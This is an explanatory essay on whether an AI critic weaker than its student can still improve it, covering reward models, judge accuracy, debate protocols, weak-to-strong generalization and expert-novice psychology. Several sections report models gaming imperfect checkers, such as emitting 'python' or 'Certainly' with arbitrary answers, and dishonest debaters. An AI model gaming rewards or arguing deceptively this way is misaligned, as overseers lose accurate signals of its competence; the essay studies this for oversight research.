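# Whether a feedback model must be competent at a skill to improve it in others

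## What the question means and how AI feedback trains a model

AI feedback is any label, score, preference or written criticism that a model produces and developers use to improve that model or another. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training chatbots in which people compare pairs of answers and the chatbot learns to write the kind they prefer. Models now do much of the comparing, largely because they are cheap. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more and one from a leading model at less than a cent. Often the model giving the feedback is the stronger of the two, or both are the same model. The harder case is when the model giving feedback is worse at the task than the model it is supposed to improve.

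In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) criticise solutions by a model with 8 billion. The problems come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On its own, the small model solves far fewer of these problems than the large one. What would it need to know for its criticism to help?

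### Four skills

A much easier problem is enough to illustrate the question. How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or by 10? Suppose the large model finds 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10, adds them, and answers 266. The right answer is 233, because the sum counts the 33 multiples of 30 twice. The large model is the student, meaning the person or model that receives feedback on its work and is meant to improve.

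Solving the problem means reaching 233 unaided. Judging the finished answer means recognizing that 266 is wrong. Locating and explaining the error means saying that the addition counts the multiples of 30 twice. Prescribing a fix means telling the student to subtract 33 or, more vaguely, to look for numbers that belong to both lists. Below, a judge is a person or model that gives a verdict, score or preference, and a critic is one that describes in words what is wrong with an answer or how to improve it.

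Someone can easily have one of these skills without the others. A checker who doesn't know how to handle overlapping lists could test the student's method on the numbers up to 30. The method gives 5 + 3 = 8, but writing the numbers out (6, 10, 12, 18, 20, 24, 30) gives seven, so the checker knows the method fails but may still not know why. Someone else may solve the problem by another route, get 233, and reject 266 without reading the student's working. And a critic that responds to every counting problem with "make sure you haven't counted anything twice" will occasionally give perfect advice without having judged the student's work.

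In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made similar distinctions. They trained models jointly to answer questions, judge whether an answer has a flaw, write a criticism, and revise the answer in response. In one example, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, the critic objects that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten summary mentions Minecraft. They also trained models to judge whether a criticism is valid and helpful, which is necessary if critics make mistakes. They consider the gap between recognizing a poor answer and describing its flaw worth measuring, since a model might be able to do the first but not the second.

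Jin and colleagues require only that their critic suggest a direction that does not mislead. It need not solve the problem, supply the answer, find every error or plan the revision in detail. But avoiding misleading suggestions may take more competence than it seems to. The bad advice "round 1,000 ÷ 6 up to 167" sounds about as sensible as the good advice "check for double counting", and a critic needs to know something about the problem to offer only the second.

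### What each form of feedback demands

Labeling an answer right or wrong requires only the ability to judge it. Scoring also requires consistency, because a 7 for one answer has to mean roughly what a 7 means for another. Comparing two answers is less demanding in one respect, because the judge can rank a solution with one arithmetic slip above a solution with a hopeless method without knowing whether either is correct. However, Saunders and colleagues point out that people typically spend several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit of information.

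A written critique can carry far more information than a label, but it can also go wrong in more ways. For instance, it can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason and lead the student to change a sound step. Step-by-step labels fall between the two. The judge marks each line of the working as correct, neutral or incorrect, which requires locating the error but not explaining it. Some feedback combines these forms. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes generative reward models, which give a score along with written reasoning.

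A judge needs less expertise when it has a reference answer or a rubric. Given a reference answer of 233, it can reject 266 without doing any mathematics. A rubric, as Lambert describes it, is a list of criteria for one prompt that the judge checks one by one, for example that the reply suggests exactly five artefacts and that each comes from a different culture. Whoever writes the rubric still needs the expertise, and the writer is often another model with a reference answer. An experiment that gives the judge this kind of help measures something different from one that doesn't.

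### How the feedback changes the student

Language models write one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make the tokens of a chosen text more probable. Developers can use the judge's labels as that text, so that the student learns to output them. When a stronger model trained this way on a weaker model's labels ends up better than the weaker model, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization. Developers can also use the labels as a filter. For example, the student writes eight solutions, the judge accepts three, and developers fine-tune the student on those three. Lambert calls this rejection sampling. The student therefore trains only on its own writing, which the judge has selected.

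Reinforcement learning uses a longer chain:

1. The student writes two answers to each of many prompts, and the judge picks the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model on these picks. It is usually a language model altered to output a single number for each answer. If it gives r₁ to the preferred answer and r₂ to the other, training reduces the quantity −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With equal scores the quantity is 0.69; when the preferred answer leads by 2, it falls to 0.13.
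3. The student writes fresh answers and the reward model scores them.
4. A learning algorithm makes the answers that scored above average more probable and the rest less so, while a penalty keeps the student from drifting too far from where it started.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) both use a language model as the judge in this scheme. *Constitutional AI*, from the AI company Anthropic, was an early and influential account of the method. Its judge is given a written principle and two answers, laid out as a multiple-choice question. The reward model is trained to match the probabilities the judge assigns to the two options, so the training target reflects the judge's uncertainty. Developers can also skip the separate reward model and have the judge score each new answer directly.

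In this scheme the student gets scores without reasons, and it learns only from differences between scores. If the algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same problem, the student learns nothing when the judge gives all eight attempts the same score, whether they are all good or all bad. Systematic mistakes by the judge are a worse problem than random ones, because random errors partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, whereas the student can learn to satisfy a consistent preference for long answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while AI preferences are biased but not very noisy.

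Critique followed by revision gives feedback in words. In the version by Bai and colleagues, a model answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The developers prompt the same model to criticise its answer according to a principle and then rewrite it, and they repeat this with other principles. Finally, they fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers, without the criticisms, so that it gives the better answer straight away.

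Jin and colleagues run the student over its original solution twice, once with the critique and once without. They then train the student without the critique to match the token probabilities it gave with the critique. They keep a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. The correctness check comes from a source other than the weak critic, so the method does not rely on the critic's competence alone. Lambert describes a related method used by the makers of the coding tool Cursor. A judge with a list of common bugs inserts hints into the student's work, and training then teaches the student to do without them. Researchers call such hints privileged information, meaning facts about the task that the critic has and the student does not.

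"The feedback worked" can mean that the critic spotted a wrong answer, that its feedback helped the student correct that answer, or that the student does better on new problems without the critic. None of these guarantees the next. A corrected answer is especially easy to misread as evidence that the critique helped, because the student might have found its mistake if simply told to try again. The natural comparison for any claim that a critique helped is revision without one, which Saunders and colleagues call "direct refinement".

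### Measuring a judge

Suppose a student gives ten answers, of which eight are right, and two judges grade them.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Judge A | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject | reject | accept | reject |
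| Judge B | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |

Judge A is correct about seven answers and Judge B about eight, although Judge B accepts every answer. The usual remedy is to measure accuracy on correct and incorrect answers separately. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, which is 0.75 for Judge A (6 out of 8) and 1 for Judge B. The true negative rate is the share of incorrect answers that a judge rejects, which is 0.5 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, so Judge A gets 0.625 and Judge B gets 0.5, the level of chance. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of programs that check the work of AI agents, rescales balanced accuracy so that a judge that always gives the same verdict gets 0 and a perfect judge gets 100.

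Balanced accuracy can hide a large difference between how well a judge handles correct and incorrect answers. A lenient judge that accepts 95% of correct answers but rejects only 30% of incorrect ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.625, the same as Judge A. For this reason, *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking advanced mathematics, adds the harmonic mean of the two rates, which drops when either rate is low. The harmonic mean is 0.6 for Judge A and 0.46 for the lenient judge.

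The two kinds of mistake also harm training differently. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer teaches the student that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one merely withholds a reward. That seems correct for filtering, where a rejected answer is left out of the training set. It is less clearly correct for reinforcement learning, where an answer that scores below its group's average becomes less probable, so a judge that rejects unusual but valid solutions would train the student to avoid them.

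### Bringing out an ability or adding one

How much the judge must know depends a good deal on what the student can already do. Suppose a student solves a problem on one attempt in twenty. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 64 attempts to estimate solving ability, and in that many attempts this student has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If a judge can pick out the successes, training can reinforce them, and the student may end up solving the problem nearly every time without ever being shown how. This is called elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the student already had rather than giving it a new one. If all 64 attempts fail, the judge has no success to pick out, and the student must either get the missing idea from a critic or come across it by chance in a later attempt.

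Lambert once described most of the training that follows a model's initial training on internet text in these terms, comparing the initial model to a racing car's chassis that the team spends a season tuning. He now expects this description to hold mainly for light training, because developers put a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning. A long training run might combine steps the student could already take into a solution it had never produced, and whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition. Counting successes over many attempts is a workable test, but it is weak on multiple-choice questions, because a student that knows nothing will soon guess the right option.

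### The competing answers

The strong thesis is that a critic cannot teach a skill it lacks. The argument is that the reliability of a verdict depends on how well the judge understands what a right answer looks like. A judge that cannot solve the problem will guess or, worse, approve the mistakes it would have made itself, and training will pass those mistakes on to the student. Developers tend to act on a milder version of this thesis. Zhou and colleagues note that developers usually use the strongest available models as judges, assuming that models better at solving problems are also better at judging answers. Bai and colleagues hope that AI can supervise AI, provided the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to that of the model it supervises.

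The opposite thesis is that checking is easier than doing, so a critic can teach what it cannot do. The prime factors of a large number, for example, are hard to find but easy to confirm by multiplying them. If most tasks were like that, a judge with almost no ability to solve them could still give nearly perfect verdicts. Saunders and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, concede that some tasks are different. Assessing a plan for solving climate change may require answering economic questions that are themselves very hard to check.

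Several positions lie in between, and they differ on which model needs the competence. Jin and colleagues place most of it in the student, which already has the knowledge and needs a hint that does not mislead it. If they are right, weak critics should help a student use what it knows but do badly where it lacks the idea altogether. Elasky and colleagues consider a critic that advises a judge. In their view, the critic has to sort right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does, and the judge has to check the critic's claims rather than accept them. A critic no better at sorting than the judge should then add nothing, however well either of them solves problems.

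Solving ability may also matter only over part of its range. Below some level the feedback would be noise, above a higher level extra skill would add little, and both levels would shift with the difficulty of the task. Or information might substitute for skill, such as an answer key, a set of tests or the result of running the student's code. A weak critic with the answer key could then outperform a strong critic without it. An experiment that withholds the key from the critic but later uses it to discard bad critiques would test the effects of skill and information together.

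## How much an imperfect judge can teach in theory

### Answers that carry their own evidence

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by dividing by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, because the smallest factor is 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. As numbers get longer, the search becomes impractical long before the multiplication becomes slow.

Computer scientists call 83 and 97 a certificate, meaning a short piece of evidence that lets a checker quickly confirm an answer. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has such a certificate. "Can this school have a timetable without clashes?" is in NP because a clash-free timetable is a certificate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*,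 use NP as an analogy for what ordinary reinforcement learning can reach. A supervisor who can recognize good answers lets the student find ones the supervisor couldn't, whereas demonstrating answers passes on only what the supervisor can do.

A claim can have a short certificate even when its opposite doesn't, though. A valid timetable proves that one exists, but failing to find one in a hundred attempts doesn't prove that there is none. Claims that something is the best, or that nothing is missing, often have no short certificate. If a travel adviser recommends Alaska, the answer doesn't show that every other destination is no better. A novice can't distinguish a move by a program that plays Go far better than any human from any other move. Similarly, it is easy to test whether one number is prime, but a count of the primes below a very large number can't be checked this way because there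 are far too many numbers to test.

Much of the work that models grade falls in between. In the earlier problem about multiples of 6 and 10, the bare answer 233 gives no evidence that it is correct, so a judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself. The student's working is something like a certificate, but only for a judge that can check every line.

### Questioning a stronger party

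A judge who can't check an answer directly may still be able to test it by asking questions. Suppose a student tells a colour-blind judge that two balls differ in colour. The judge holds one ball in each hand, puts them behind her back, swaps them or not on the toss of a coin, and asks the student whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, the student can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. So if the student gets all twenty right, the judge can be confident that the balls differ, even though she can't see the difference.

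This is a simple interactive proof, in which a limited checker questions a more capable party that it doesn't trust. A classic theorem shows that interactive proofs can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But the general method needs more than the judge's verdicts. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that it would require something like reading the code that implements the judgment, which they think is implausible when the judge is human.

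Debate gets around this by adding a second strong model. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue in turn before a weaker judge, and one wins exactly when the other loses. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the counting of primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and she says 95 and 74. The true figures are 95 and 73, so Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits that into 37 and 37, and Bob disputes the upper part again, which really holds 36. After about ten halvings they disagree about a single number, perhaps 961, which Alice says is prime. To rule against her, the judge only has to add pairs of numbers and find that 961 = 31 × 31.

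Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play, debate before a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in PSPACE, whereas direct judging settles only those in NP. The judge also doesn't have to read much. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for any problem that debate can decide, the number of queries the judge must make grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For an input of a million bits, that's about 20 times some constant.

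The scheme assumes that the judge can reliably settle the small question at the end, though Irving and colleagues worry that people may stick to a false belief whatever the debaters do. It also assumes that Bob knows which half of the range contains the lie. If he picked halves at random, he would reach the lie in only about one debate in a thousand. Debate therefore moves most of the required skill at counting primes from the judge to Bob, the critic, which is a serious limitation for a question about weak critics.

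Real debaters also have limited computing power. Irving and colleagues' hopes for debate depend on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question. Later theorists found a major obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which one debater can use little computation to produce a dishonest argument that an equally able opponent cannot efficiently refute. Li and colleagues describe attempts to solve it. A 2024 protocol works for debaters with limited computing power but covers fewer problems. A 2025 protocol covers more, provided the argument can be broken into parts so that small errors in the parts don't overturn the whole. However, the 2025 protocol guarantees honesty only on average over questions, while Li and colleagues' own protocol guarantees it for each question.

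Their main example is a claim that holds if most of the published papers on a topic support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to errors. She then loses, even if her conclusion is right, unless she can find a less sensitive argument for it.

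This is the most encouraging result in the debate literature for a weak critic, because Bob needs to understand only how the parts of the argument fit together. But if each statement breaks down into further statements, the chances of catching a lie at each level are multiplied together. With a one in four chance at each of five levels, a single run may have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching the lie. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats the judge purely as a source of verdicts. Mathematical proofs are close to the worst case, because a single bad step invalidates the proof, and a critic who picks one of 100 steps at random finds the bad one only one time in 100. Alice needs competence as well. Irving's comments on the requirements of a later form of debate include the condition that the first debater knows how to answer the claims correctly.

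### A judge that errs at random

Ordinary training requires less than this. The judge can be wrong about individual answers, as long as it scores correct answers higher than incorrect ones on average.

Let t be the judge's true positive rate, n its true negative rate, and p the share of the student's answers that are correct. An answer earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. Correct answers earn t on average, and wrong ones earn 1 − n, because the judge mistakenly accepts that share of them. The expected reward is therefore

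pt + (1 − p)(1 − n) = (1 − n) + p(t + n − 1).

The first term on the right is what a student would earn by always being wrong. The second grows with p whenever t + n is greater than 1, or equivalently, whenever the judge's balanced accuracy is above 0.5. Under these assumptions, any judge better than chance pushes the student in the right direction, even if it can't solve any of the problems itself.

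How much a judge rewards improvement varies a lot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a case in which a judge's true negative rate (n) fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model being judged got stronger. If t is 0.95 in both cases, a student that raises its share of correct answers (p) from 60% to 70% gains 0.063 in average reward under the stricter judge (n = 0.68) and 0.012 under the lenient one (n = 0.17). The lenient judge gives more reward overall (0.90 against 0.70 at p = 0.6), so developers can learn little from a high average reward about how much the student is learning.

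The same rates determine what happens when developers use the judge as a filter. The judge accepts pt correct answers and (1 − p)(1 − n) wrong ones, so the share correct among the answers it keeps is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)(1 − n)).

With p = 0.6 and the stricter judge, this is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.128), or about 0.82. With the lenient judge, it is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.332), or about 0.63, barely above the 0.6 without a filter. Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by t / (1 − n), which is about 3 for the stricter judge and 1.14 for the lenient one. If the student reproduced the filtered mixture exactly and the developers repeated the process, the stricter judge would bring the student above 90% correct in two rounds and the lenient one in fourteen.

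Because a filter depends on this ratio, a judge can be useful even if it rejects most correct answers. One that accepts only 30% of correct answers but just 5% of wrong ones would produce a set that is 90% correct, although it would discard four answers in five. The judge needs to be better when the student is weaker. If the student is right only 5% of the time, even the judge with n = 0.68 leaves a filtered set in which 86% of the answers are wrong.

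Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the consequences for reinforcement learning with an algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. If w is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

−η (t + n − 1) w²(1 − w)² / σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. When t + n exceeds 1, wrong answers eventually die out. When it equals 1 the student drifts, and below 1 the wrong answers take over. Errors by the judge change the speed of learning and leave its destination alone, and the authors estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when t + n − 1 is 0.5. They found the predicted boundary when they trained a small model to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards. The formula also reflects the judge's need for some success to pick out, since the rate is zero when w is 1.

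Other experiments suggest that this is somewhat too optimistic. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors also lower final accuracy when developers have a fixed training budget or penalize the student for moving far from its starting point. In one set of experiments, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a small loss on programming tests. The peak score was 0.89 when the judge misjudged 5% of correct and 5% of wrong programs, and 0.87 when it misjudged 30% of each. The peak was still 0.78 when the judge misjudged 50% of each, which made its verdicts random, so most of the score achieved with the more accurate judges did not depend on their accuracy.

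The evidence is less clear on which kind of random error does more harm. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues, the student scored 14.6 when the judge mostly accepted wrong programs and 16.0 when it mostly rejected right ones, with t + n the same in both cases. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, accepting wrong answers sometimes did more harm and rejecting right ones sometimes did, and most of these results come from a single training run per setting.

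### When a wrong answer is more convincing than a right one

All of this assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any correct answer, and equally likely to accept any wrong one. Suppose a student gives correct answers 60% of the time, clumsy wrong ones 35% of the time and persuasive wrong ones 5% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the clumsy ones and 98% of the persuasive ones. Its true negative rate on the student's initial answers is 0.70, so t + n is 1.6 and the result above seems to guarantee success. The table shows what happens if the student repeatedly learns to reproduce the mixture of answers that the judge accepts.

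| Rounds of training | Student's answers that are correct | Student's answers that the judge accepts | Judge's true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 66% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 84% | 91% | 0.02 |
| 30 | 48% | 94% | 0.02 |
| 50 | 15% | 97% | 0.02 |

At first training improves accuracy, because it removes the clumsy wrong answers. By the third round nearly all the remaining wrong answers are persuasive, the judge's true negative rate n has dropped sharply, and t + n is below 1. After that, accuracy falls while the judge's approval keeps rising. The formula still correctly predicts whether accuracy will rise or fall in each round, but n has to be measured again as training proceeds, because it depends on which wrong answers the student gives.

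In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a checker that made planned mistakes. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", the model learned to write something resembling a program and then state an arbitrary number. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the checker instead accepted any output containing "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Egashira and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether the behaviour that comes with the word tends to go with correct answers, and on how often the model already shows that behaviour before training.

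Two of their other results show that the overall error rate is a poor guide to how well the student learns. The student's progress leveled off when a checker accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer, and results were worse when it accepted them on only one side, even though it then made strictly fewer mistakes. Another checker rejected every correct answer written in English, at first nearly all of them, but this mainly caused a delay, since one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. The student often has another way to earn the reward when a checker wrongly rejects a type of answer, but wrongly accepting one gives it a reason to stop solving the problem.

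The judge's own solving ability plausibly matters most here, if judges do approve the mistakes they would have made themselves. A judge that doesn't understand overlapping lists would then accept 266 every time, yet its average accuracy over a mixed set of problems could still be excellent. But these were planted errors in simple arithmetic, and the argument doesn't establish how often real judges err in ways that a student can discover.

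### Students that improve on their labels

So far the judge has been choosing among the student's answers. In weak-to-strong generalization, the student instead learns to output the weaker model's labels, so it's surprising that it could do better than those labels. The known explanations all depend on something that prevents the student from copying the labels exactly.

The simplest result is a theorem from *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar et al., 2024), which relates a student's improvement over a weak grader to its disagreement with that grader. For example, if a student treats two essays as equivalent, it must give them the same score. Both deserve a 6, but a weak grader gives them 9 and 5. The student minimizes its squared error against the grader's scores by giving both a 7. The grader's mean squared error is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, and the student's is 1.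 The improvement of 4 exactly equals the student's mean squared disagreement with the grader.

In general, the theorem guarantees that the student improves on the weak labels by at least as much as it disagrees with them. Squared error acts like squared distance, so the trained student is the point nearest to the weak labels among all the functions it could represent. If those functions form a convex set (the average of any two is also in the set) and the truth is one of them, then the lines from the student to the weak labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is then at least the student's squared distance to the truth plus its squared distance to the labels.

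These are strong assumptions. Convexity holds if developers fit only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network, but generally not if they adjust the whole network. The requirement that the student can represent the truth matters just as much. Suppose the essays really deserved 8 and 4. The grader's 9 and 5 would have a mean squared error of 1, and the student's two 7s would have a mean squared error of 5. The student disagrees with the grader by the same amount as before, but it is now less accurate than the grader.

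*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a formula that covers both cases for linear students of this kind. The gain equals the part of the weak labels' error that the student cannot represent, minus the error the student would make even with perfect labels. This is 4 − 0 in the first version of the example and 0 − 4 in the second. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different gains for the same student, depending on whether the student can imitate their errors. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data alone, in any amount, cannot in general show which supervisor is better for the student, although a limited number of correct labels can.

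*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation that suits classification better. Its weak teacher can be as crude as a rule that calls a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule gets "an incredible waste of two hours" wrong and "a horrible waste of two hours" right. A student that represents sentences by their meaning will tend to give both the same label. If it copied the teacher's mistake on the first review, it would have to disagree with the teacher on the second and others like it, so it can match the teacher's labels better overall by correcting the mistake. A student that only counts words can copy every error by putting a large positive weight on "incredible".

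The theorem assumes that the student is robust, meaning that it usually gives an example and its neighbours (paraphrases, for instance) the same label. The data must also have a property called expansion. Any sizeable group of wrongly labelled examples must have neighbours among the correctly labelled ones, and those neighbours' share of the correctly labelled examples must be at least a fixed multiple of the group's share of the wrongly labelled ones. Finally, the teacher must be wrong on fewer than half of the labelled examples in each category. Its errors need not be random, which makes this result more realistic than the noisy-judge one.

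Expansion also makes the idea that a critic cannot teach a skill it lacks somewhat more precise. A teacher that usually handles overlapping lists correctly leaves plenty of correct neighbours around each mistake. One that always adds the two counts gets the neighbours wrong as well, so a student trained on its labels has no reason to deviate from them unless it sees a resemblance to another type of problem that the teacher gets right. In that case the correction depends on the student's knowledge, as in Jin and colleagues' account of weak critics.

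The gain can also disappear when the student trains on too few or too many teacher-labelled examples. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study linear regression with a teacher and student of the same kind. With too few examples the student learns too little to beat the teacher, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's errors. More feedback from a weak source can therefore be worse than less, even when the quality of the labels stays the same. In some conditions the student beats the teacher within two separate ranges of example counts, and in others it does so with any number of examples below the number of parameters.

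Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that when a target has no simple trend to pick up, a student starting from random parameters fails to learn it even with correct labels. Pre-training can put the student close enough to the truth for weak labels to pull it closer. In their analysis, the guaranteed pull is proportional to μd − φ, where d is the remaining distance to the truth, μ measures how steeply the loss falls towards it, and φ is the largest error that the weak labels introduce into the direction of training. Once d has shrunk to φ/μ, the guarantee ends and progress stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias. They also tested hundreds of intermediate versions of two families of language models, and found that the gain from weak labels appeared fairly abruptly as pre-training progressed. These results are consistent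 with Zeinalpour and Najafi's, because their linear problem is easy enough to learn without pre-training.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model that ranks a student's answers correctly can still teach extremely slowly if it gives them nearly equal scores, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves. Suppose a student produces four answers equally often. One reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which is a perfect ranking. Another scores them 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, which swaps the middle two. In basic policy-gradient training, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average. The push towards the best answer is therefore 0.25 × 0.015, or about 0.004, under the accurate model and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 under the other. The less accurate model teaches about 33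 times faster.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix this example. So would an algorithm that divides scores by their spread within each group, though it would also magnify any noise. Neither helps when the scores are identical, which can happen often. If a student solves a problem once in 20 attempts, even a flawless judge will mark all eight attempts in a group wrong about two-thirds of the time. A less capable judge might be more useful on such a problem if it gave partial credit for promising steps and those steps really did bring attempts closer to a solution. The spread also depends on the student, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one model's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy alone cannot identify the best reward model, and that the best one for one student may be a poor choice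 for another.

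## How experts and novices differ at finding errors

The harm an imperfect judge does depends largely on whether it misses errors at random or misses the ones the student also tends to make. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1980s, usually by giving skilled and unskilled participants the same material and comparing their responses. The samples are mostly small, but the tasks closely resemble the work of a judge or critic.

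### Noticing, diagnosing and repairing

Research on writing separates the steps most clearly. In 1986 and 1987 Linda Flower, John Hayes and their colleagues extended an influential model of how people write. According to *Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*, a review of such models, they added reading to evaluate, selecting a strategy and executing the revision. A reviser has to detect a problem and choose what to do about it, but can sometimes skip the diagnosis. An author can delete a confusing paragraph and write a new one without working out why it was confusing, but an author who sees that "it" could refer to two things needs to change only one word.

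A critic usually has to diagnose a problem as well as detect it, because a student who is told only "this paragraph is confusing" still has to work out why and fix it. Novices also notice a narrower range of problems. Hayes and colleagues found that first-year university students mostly worked on problems within single sentences, while experienced writers also dealt with problems in the text as a whole.

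Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia gave pupils cue cards that led them through the missing steps of comparing their text with what they had meant, diagnosing any mismatch and acting on it. The pupils reflected more on their writing, but the writing didn't improve. Prompting people to look for problems apparently does little if they don't know how to fix the ones they find.

Debugging is easier to score, because a corrected program either works or doesn't. Michaeli and Romeike (2019), who study how to teach debugging, cite a list of what it can require: knowledge of what the program is meant to do, what it actually does, the programming language, programming in general, common bugs, and techniques for finding them. Not every bug requires all of these. A payroll clerk who has never written code can notice that the program has paid someone twice, but finding the faulty line takes more of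 this knowledge.

Gugerty and Olson (1986) gave buggy programs to novice and expert programmers. The experts fixed them faster and more often, mainly because they understood the programs sooner and so made better first guesses about the cause. Novices often added new bugs while looking for the original one. Other work found that inexperienced debuggers were weak at every step. They tested too little to notice bugs, made little use of a bug's effects to narrow down its cause, and readily tried small repairs that sometimes made no sense. When a repair failed, they were poor at undoing it. A written tutorial on a few general strategies only marginally increased the use of those strategies.

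Misdiagnosing a bug can do more harm than missing it, because the programmer may break something that worked while trying to fix it. A critic's misdiagnosis can presumably do similar harm, although the student can refuse bad advice. But in the writing and debugging experiments, the same person found and repaired each problem, so the results don't show whether someone else could have used the diagnosis, or whether anyone wrote a better program the next time.

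### Recognizing what kind of problem it is

Before checking a solution, a critic has to decide roughly how the problem should be solved. A critic who misreads the problem will compare the student's work with the wrong method. The classic evidence on how people read problems is in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981).

In one study, eight advanced doctoral candidates in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil or paper. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, and both could reproduce their piles almost exactly when asked to sort again. But the undergraduates sorted by the objects in the problem, making piles such as "blocks on inclined planes", while the experts sorted by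 the physical law that governs the solution, such as conservation of energy. The experts were also slower, taking about 45 seconds per problem on the first sort, compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

In a second test, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems that varied the objects independently of the physical laws needed to solve them. Two of the problems described the same situation but ended with different questions, which required different laws. A novice who had taken one mechanics course again sorted the problems by surface features. He also labeled a pile "conservation of energy" when its two problems mentioned energy but required conservation of momentum. He knew the right vocabulary but applied it to the wrong problems, which would be worrying in a critic because the advice would sound expert.

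The novices noticed the relevant details but didn't connect them to a principle. When eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them decide how hard each problem was, the novices circled nearly all the words the experts did, plus others. When explaining their choice of method, two physicists kept mentioning things the problems didn't state, such as that there was a "before" and an "after" or that no outside force was acting, while two novices almost never did.

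Novices also struggled to choose a method. When asked to say everything they could about inclined plane problems, one novice listed the angle, the mass of the block, the friction and so on, and mentioned conservation of energy only briefly at the end. An expert began with two alternative laws and said when each applies. When the other two novices, who both had an A in mechanics, had to state their "basic approach" to a problem, they either offered generalities about relating formulas to each other or simply started writing equations. So a good grade in a subject doesn't guarantee that someone can say in a sentence how to approach a problem, which a critic often needs to do.

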